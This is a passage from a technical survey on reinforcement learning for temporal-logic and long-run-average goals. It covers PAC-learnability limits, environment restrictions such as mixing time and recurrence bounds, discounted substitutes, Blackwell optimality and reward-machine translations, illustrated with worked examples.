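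The mirror-image construction fails here because the blocks never settle into a repeating pattern that a finite machine could produce. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in the literature like their example, and they conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, PAC-learnable objectives already in use. Their earlier theorem confirms this for LTL goals, but nobody seems to have tested the conjecture more widely. Later researchers have mostly studied what else a learner must know to pursue a limit goal.

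### Dropping a premise

The impossibility theorem applies to learners that must reach any accuracy the user asks for, in every finite environment, after a number of samples fixed in advance. Pranav Ashok and colleagues dropped the accuracy requirement in 2019. Their algorithm runs for a given time and then reports a policy with the best error bound it has found. As Yang and colleagues point out, that error bound may be 1, which guarantees nothing. Other researchers replace the goal with a discounted version, or drop the sample bound and ask only for success in the limit. The results below keep the original goal and the sample bound but restrict the environments.

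The simplest restriction is a lower bound on the smallest positive transition probability. Suppose the learner knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. If it presses 6,905 times in the same state and nothing changes, it can conclude that pressing never changes that state, because if a change were possible, the probability of not seeing one would be at most 0.001. Without the lower bound, no number of presses without a change would justify this conclusion. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, recall that such a bound makes goals like "green at some time" PAC-learnable. They add that the core task for every ω-regular goal, and so for every LTL goal, is to reach a suitable set of states.

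Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, instead assume a bound on how long it takes to observe an environment's long-run behaviour. An agent that follows a fixed memoryless policy in a finite environment almost surely enters a set of states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. The *ε-recurrence time* $T$ of the policy is the smallest number of steps in which, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the agent visits every state of such a set twice. The environment's $T$ is the largest of these times over all deterministic memoryless policies. In the mirror-image machines with ε = 0.05, $T$ is about 30 steps for $p = 0.1$ and about 3 million for $p = 10^{-6}$.

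The algorithm of Perez and colleagues takes $T$ as an input and builds a model of the environment. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and it treats a state-action pair as known after

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{|S|^2T^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

tries. In the model, known pairs have the frequencies that the agent has observed, and unknown pairs lead straight to success. This optimism makes the best policy in the model seek out unknown pairs. The algorithm runs that policy for $T$ steps from the start, updates the model and repeats. It stops when the policy can reach only known pairs within $T$ steps.

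With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy is 6ε-optimal. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the sample bound is $|S|^3|A|T^3/\varepsilon^4$, which is polynomial if we count $T$ as a parameter.

These numbers are very conservative. In one experiment, an agent had to visit two cells of a grid infinitely often and avoid a trap. With 12 states (including those of the automaton for the goal), 4 actions, $T = 19$, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the optimum. Training took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues saw no run end with a suboptimal policy. On a chain of eight states, a much smaller $k$ was usually enough.

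They also show how to derive a bound on $T$ from the smallest positive transition probability, but the bound can be extremely weak. If that probability is 0.2 in the grid, as the rules of movement suggest, the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19.

For reachability goals, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, assume that the learner knows the *expected conditional distance*, the average number of steps to reach the target in the cases where it is reached. If this distance is $D$ for a near-optimal policy, then by Markov's inequality at most a share ε of the policy's successes take longer than $D/\varepsilon$ steps, so the learner can cut the problem off at that horizon and lose little. In the mirror-image machines, $D$ is $1/p$.

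*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends this approach to two players who take turns, with a number of samples polynomial in the distance. The players oppose each other in the final game but have to learn together. Otherwise the player who wants to avoid the target could end every practice game by moving straight to it, which would prevent the other player from learning anything, even though the same move would lose the real game.

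*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) covers games in which players move at the same time. Its guarantee for infinite histories assumes that from every state some combination of strategies reaches the target with probability 1. This assumption excludes the mirror-image machines, because a broken machine never recovers.

For the long-run average, a common restriction is a bound on the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer matters, whatever the policy. This bound also excludes the mirror-image machines, in which early chance events determine a permanent final state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains why the number of samples must still grow in proportion to the mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$. In the hardest environments, each independent observation of an action's effect takes about $t_{\text{mix}}$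 steps, and detecting a difference of ε between two actions takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ such observations, so the total is about $t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon^2$ steps.

Recent work often uses the *span* in place of the mixing time. The span is roughly the most that a better starting state can add to the total reward under an optimal policy. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) achieves the smallest possible number of samples, up to a constant factor, if the learner knows an upper bound on the span. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) removes this requirement. But the number of samples sufficient for a given accuracy still depends on the span, so a user who doesn't know the span can't calculate that number in advance.

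Sampling alone cannot confirm any of these assumptions, because a transition to a trap may be too rare to have appeared in the samples. The user has to get the bound from another source, such as knowledge of how the machine works. Engineers usually establish that a failure is rare, for example that it happens less than once in a million hours. But a learner that relies on a smallest transition probability needs assurance that every failure is either impossible or common enough to show up during training.

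## Discounted substitutes for limit goals

A designer can replace a limit goal with a continuous utility instead of restricting the environments. The utility has an adjustable parameter, such as a discount factor, which the designer moves towards a value that recovers the original goal. At each fixed setting the utility has a horizon, so an agent can estimate it from a prefix of the history and learn to pursue it from a bounded number of samples.

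A discounted substitute cannot match a limit goal on every history. By Baire's theorem, no sequence of continuous utilities converges on every history to the long-run average, "infinitely often" or "eventually always". But the agent only needs a good policy, and in a finite environment, optimizing a substitute can produce one even if the substitute assigns some histories the wrong utility.

### From the discounted sum to the average

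Let $A_n$ be the running average of the rewards after $n$ steps, and let $D_\gamma$ be the discounted sum multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Writing each reward as $nA_n - (n-1)A_{n-1}$ and collecting terms gives

$$D_\gamma = (1-\gamma)^2\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,\gamma^{n-1}A_n.$$

The factors in front of the $A_n$ are positive and add up to 1, so $D_\gamma$ is a weighted average of the running averages. As γ approaches 1, the total weight on the first $N$ running averages shrinks to zero for any fixed $N$. If the running averages converge, $D_\gamma$ therefore converges to the same limit. This is an Abelian theorem, and its converse is a Tauberian theorem. Hardy and Littlewood proved that if rewards are bounded and $D_\gamma$ converges as γ approaches 1, the running averages also converge.

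On the doubling blocks, the running average swings between 1/3 and 2/3, so $D_\gamma$ cannot converge either. For γ close to 1, however, $D_\gamma$ moves only between about 0.497 and 0.503, completing one swing each time $1-\gamma$ shrinks by a factor of four. Someone who computed it to two decimals would get 0.50 every time and might mistake this for the long-run average.

Even when the average converges, how close γ must be to 1 depends on the history. A light that is red for 10,000 steps and then green forever has a long-run average of 1, but with γ = 0.999 its discounted score is about 0.00005.

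Hutter also compares the two criteria by keeping the weights fixed and increasing the step $k$ from which rewards are counted. The discounted score at step $k$ is then the weighted average of the rewards from that step onwards. If the weights never increase and have a finite sum, and both this score and the running average converge, their limits are equal. Either can converge without the other. If the light alternates between green and red, the running average converges to 1/2, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted score alternates between 0.526 and 0.474. On the doubling blocks, weights that shrink as slowly as $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ give a score that converges to 1/2, while the running average doesn't converge. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, one limit exists exactly when the other does.

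### Policies that stay optimal near γ = 1

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that in a known environment with finitely many states and actions, some memoryless policy is optimal for every γ above some threshold below 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell optimal*. Because one exists, an agent in such an environment doesn't have to take the limit as γ approaches 1.

The proof compares the deterministic memoryless policies, of which there are finitely many. For each γ, one of them is optimal. The value of such a policy solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients contain γ, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The values of two policies are therefore equal either for all γ or for only finitely many. Above the largest γ at which two policies' values cross, the ranking doesn't change, so the same policy remains optimal.

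By the Abelian theorem, a Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the expected long-run average, but a policy that maximises the average may not be Blackwell optimal. For example, a light that is red once and then green for ever has the same average as one that is always green. The always-green light has a higher discounted value at every discount factor, so a Blackwell-optimal policy would choose it.

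In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023), Julien Grand-Clément and Marek Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* of an environment as the threshold above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted sum is also Blackwell optimal. They prove that it exists in every finite Markov decision process, so an agent that knows an upper bound on it can also obtain the best long-run average by solving one discounted problem.

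This only recovers the average of whatever the designer rewards. In the three-state machine, where waiting gives green 90 per cent of the time and pressing eventually locks the light on green with probability 0.8, the scaled discounted count is 0.9 for waiting and $0.08\gamma/(1-0.9\gamma)$ for pressing. The value for pressing rises only towards 0.8 as γ approaches 1, so waiting is optimal for every γ. Yet waiting never achieves "eventually always green", while pressing achieves it with probability 0.8.

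### No discount factor serves every environment

Suppose an agent must choose once and for all between a reward of 0.5 at every step and a reward of 0 for 100 steps followed by 1 at every later step. The scaled discounted sums are 0.5 and $\gamma^{100}$. Patience wins only if

$$\gamma > 2^{-1/100} \approx 0.9931,$$

although it doubles the long-run average. With γ = 0.99, the agent accepts a delay of 68 steps and refuses one of 69. The break-even delay is $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$, the same as Hutter's effective horizon.

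| Delay before the higher reward | γ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.9330 |
| 100 steps | 0.9931 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.99931 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.9999993 |

For any γ below 1, a long enough delay makes the agent choose the option with the lower average.

Limiting the number of states doesn't help. A waiting state can replace the fixed delay. It gives no reward, and the agent leaves it with probability $p$ at each step, then receives a reward of 1 per step forever. Waiting is then worth $\gamma p/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, which exceeds 0.5 only if γ is above $1/(1+p)$. This threshold is about 0.990 for $p = 0.01$ and about 0.999999 for $p = 10^{-6}$. An agent that doesn't know $p$ cannot calculate how large γ must be.

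### Rewards for "infinitely often" and "eventually always"

Giving a reward of 1 for each green light can favour the wrong policy for the goal "green infinitely often", because the goal does not depend on the frequency of green lights. A policy that guarantees a green light at every tenth step achieves the goal with certainty, but its average reward is only 0.1. A policy that leads to constant green or constant red with equal probability achieves the goal with probability 0.5 and has an expected average reward of 0.5. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) give an example of this kind and propose a different scheme in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

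One method runs an automaton for the goal alongside the environment. The goal holds if the automaton makes certain *accepting* transitions infinitely often. After each accepting transition, an imaginary lottery ends the run in success with probability $1-\zeta$, and the agent maximises its chance of ending this way. A history with $N$ accepting transitions succeeds with probability $1-\zeta^N$, and one with infinitely many succeeds with probability 1.

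The score of a memoryless policy is never below its true chance of meeting the goal, and exceeds it by at most $(1-\zeta)f$, where $f$ is the expected number of accepting transitions before the process settles into its final set of states. This error vanishes as ζ approaches 1. Hahn and colleagues prove that every finite environment has a threshold below 1 such that, for any ζ above it, the best policy under the lottery is also the best for the goal. If the agent can meet the goal with certainty, this is true for every ζ.

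"Eventually always green" needs an automaton that makes a guess. The agent gets an extra action, which declares that the light will stay green from now on. Every later green light counts as an accepting transition, and one red light voids the declaration permanently. Suppose that the agent in the three-state machine declares at once and waits. It wins the lottery before a red light with probability

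$$\frac{0.9(1-\zeta)}{1-0.9\zeta}.$$

If the agent presses until the light locks on green and then declares, it meets the goal with probability 0.8. At ζ = 0.5, the first plan scores higher, at 0.818, although it never meets the goal. The second plan scores higher if ζ exceeds 5/9. If waiting showed a red light only once in a million steps, ζ would have to exceed about 0.999996 for the second plan to score higher.

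Learning can require a higher ζ than the theory does. In one of Hahn and colleagues' tests, the first choice between two actions determined the outcome. One action led to certain failure after many accepting transitions, and the other led to certain success without any along the way. In theory, any ζ should work here. But after 20,000 training episodes of 80 steps each, a low ζ left the estimated values of the two actions so close that the learner treated the actions as equally good and succeeded half the time. With ζ closer to 1, it picked the right action.

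The lottery score is also still discontinuous, because a first green light can raise it from 0 to $1-\zeta$ or more after any number of red lights. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes the score continuous by discounting the other steps too. An accepting state gives a reward of $1-\gamma_B$ and multiplies the weight of all later rewards by $\gamma_B$. Any other state gives no reward and multiplies that weight by $\gamma$. Both factors are below 1, so the score has a horizon. For $\gamma = 0.9999$ and an error of 0.01, the horizon is about 46,000 steps.

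Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of a policy converges to its chance of meeting the goal as γ approaches 1, provided that $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_B)$ tends to 0. This condition makes the cost of waiting small compared with the gain from one more accepting state. Here are both scores for "green infinitely often", with ζ = $\gamma_B$ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999:

| Light | Goal | Lottery | Two discount factors |
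|---|---|---|---|
| Green for 100 steps, then red for ever | 0 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Green at steps 1, 101, 201, … | 1 | 1 | 0.506 |
| Green only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 1 | 1 | 0.122 |

If $1-\gamma$ stays equal to $(1-\gamma_B)^2$ as both factors approach 1, the first two scores in the last column converge to the right values, but the third goes to 0 instead. Making γ approach 1 faster can correct the third score, but by Baire's theorem the scores of some other histories will still fail to converge to the right values. The convergence proof still holds because a memoryless policy in a finite environment almost surely never produces green lights that thin out in this way.

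### Operators that expire

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, change the language of goals itself. Each "always" or "eventually" in a formula applies only for a random time, and expires with a fixed probability at every step. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, who restate the definition, this probability is θ. (Littman and colleagues write μ, sometimes for the chance of expiring and sometimes for the chance of continuing.)

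"Always green" then means that the light stays green until the operator expires. If the first red light comes at step $r$ and the operator can expire after each green light, the score is $1-(1-\theta)^{r-1}$. "Eventually green" scores $(1-\theta)^{r-1}$ if the first green light comes at step $r$. Both utilities are continuous, and as $\theta$ approaches 0 they converge to the original goals on every history. For the nested operator "eventually always", no choice of expiry probabilities gives convergence on every history, again by Baire's theorem.

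The benefit for learning shows up when failures are rare. Suppose one action keeps the light green for ever, and another lets it turn red with probability $\varepsilon$ per step. The chance of "always green" is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, however small ε is. With an expiring operator, starting from a green light, the second action scores

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+\varepsilon-\theta\varepsilon}.$$

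For θ = 0.001 and ε = 0.000001 this is about 0.999, so an agent that cannot tell the two actions apart loses almost nothing. But the window then has an average length of 1,000 steps, so a machine that fails once in 10,000 steps would still score about 0.91, which is too high if the light must never turn red.

Expiring operators also carry over between environments better than simple penalties. In an example from Littman and colleagues, one route to a goal passes through a bad state for exactly one step. The other avoids bad states unless the agent slips, which happens with probability $p$ and leaves it stuck in a bad state for ever. An agent that wants to reach the goal without entering a bad state should take the second route for any $p$ below 1. With γ = 0.8 and a reward of 1 for the goal, a penalty above 0.16 per bad step makes the agent choose the second route if $p$ = 0.1. If $p$ = 0.3,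 no penalty does, because the discounted number of bad steps is $5p$ = 1.5 on the second route and 1 on the first. The expiring formula "no bad state until the goal" gives the first route a score of 0 whatever $p$ is. It needs one bit of memory to record whether the agent has entered a bad state.

Another variant weights each operator by how long the agent takes to satisfy it. If the operators have different discount factors, their relative weights change at every step, so an agent may need infinite memory to keep track of time. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) avoids this by giving all operators the same factor.

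### Limits on translation

A Wadge reduction has to translate every history correctly. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) requires only a reward for which every optimal policy is also optimal for the goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. The reward may depend on the states, the actions and the goal, but not on the probabilities, because a learner doesn't know them.

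No discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole past, makes an agent maximise the probability of "green at some time" for all transition probabilities. Suppose pressing turns the light green for ever with probability $p$ and otherwise breaks the machine. Waiting puts the machine on standby, where it stays with probability $q$ at each step, and otherwise the light turns green for ever. If $p = q = 1$, pressing succeeds and waiting never does, so the reward must favour pressing by some margin. If $p$ and $q$ are very slightly below 1, waiting eventually succeeds with probability 1, while pressing sometimes fails. But the machine will probably stay on standby until later rewards have almost no weight in the discounted sum, so the expected rewards hardly change and the agent still presses.

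This argument does not apply to the schemes of Hahn and Bozkurt, because they adjust ζ or γ to the environment. Alur and colleagues point out that the thresholds depend on the unknown probabilities, so a user can only guess a high value.

Alur and colleagues also consider translations that modify the environment, for example by adding states. They call a goal *robust* if the best policy for a slightly inaccurate model is near-optimal in the true environment. Discounted sums are robust, but "always" goals and the long-run average are not. Suppose a translation from "always" goals to discounted sums doesn't depend on the environment's probabilities, and each step of the new environment uses at most one step of the original. Alur and colleagues prove that no such translation guarantees that a sufficiently good policy for the substitute is near-optimal for the original goal.

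Average rewards can express more. For "green at some time", a machine can give a reward of 1 per step from the first green light onwards, and its expected average then equals the probability that a green light appears. For "infinitely often", Alur and colleagues show that no finite reward machine works in all environments if its only input is the colours of the lights. If green lights are rare enough, the machine's average is almost the same as for constant red, so a 99.9 per cent chance of constant green gets a higher expected average than the certainty of a green light now and then. They left open whether a machine that also takes states and actions as input could do better.

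### Average rewards with memory

In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le and colleagues proved that every goal a finite automaton can recognise can be translated into an average-reward objective. The translation doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, but it does need memory. If each reward depended only on the current move, a car that visits the petrol station once and then stays at home would have the same average reward as one that never leaves home.

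Their reward machine records the automaton's state and every transition so far. When these transitions contain a loop or a larger set of states in which the agent could apparently stay forever and meet the goal, the machine assigns one action to each of those states. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent takes the assigned actions. If the agent takes a different action, the reward stops until a new transition appears.

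In the three-state machine, waiting at first appears to keep the light green, so the reward machine rewards it. When a red light first interrupts the green, the reward machine records that waiting can lead to red and stops rewarding it. The long-run average for always waiting is therefore 0. Once the light locks on green, the reward machine soon gives a reward of 1 per step forever, so always pressing has an expected average of 0.8. Each policy's average now equals its probability of achieving "eventually always green".

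The general proof is similar. An agent that stays in an apparently good set of states almost surely sees every transition that its actions there can cause, so it cannot earn rewards forever by mistake. The expected average reward is therefore at most the chance of meeting the goal, and an agent that follows the prescriptions can make it equal the best possible chance. So any policy that is ε-optimal for the average is also ε-optimal for the goal. The drawback is the machine's size, since the number of possible sets of recorded transitions grows exponentially. If the learner knows in advance which transitions are possible, a machine about as small as the automaton is enough.

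Average rewards also suit continuing tasks, which never reset. In 2025, Kazemi and colleagues studied average-reward learning for ω-regular and mean-payoff goals in such tasks. They describe the ω-regular goals with Büchi automata that are "good for MDPs", meaning that the agent can resolve the automaton's nondeterministic choices as it acts without lowering its best chance of success.

### Learning in the limit

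To learn the best policy for an average reward, Le and colleagues return to discounting and raise γ in rounds. In round $k$, they run a PAC learner for the discounted sum with

$$\gamma = 1-\tfrac1k,\qquad \varepsilon=\tfrac1k,\qquad \delta=\tfrac1{k^2}.$$

The failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Because there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, every successful round produces a policy with the best long-run average once γ is close enough to 1 and ε is small enough. The output is therefore always optimal from some round onwards. Together with the translation, this gives, for every ω-regular goal, a learner that succeeds in the limit.

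The result is compatible with the theorem that non-finitary goals in temporal logic are not PAC-learnable, because learning in the limit needs no sample bound fixed in advance. It requires only that, in each environment, the output stays optimal after some round. This round can be arbitrarily late, and the learner cannot tell from the samples whether it has been reached.

In the earlier example, the agent leaves the waiting state with probability $p$ per step, and waiting is better than taking the lower reward only if γ exceeds $1/(1+p)$. In Le and colleagues' schedule, γ first passes this threshold after round $1+1/p$. If $p$ is one in a million, this is round 1,000,001, and for most of the rounds before it, a learner that makes no mistakes will recommend the lower reward.
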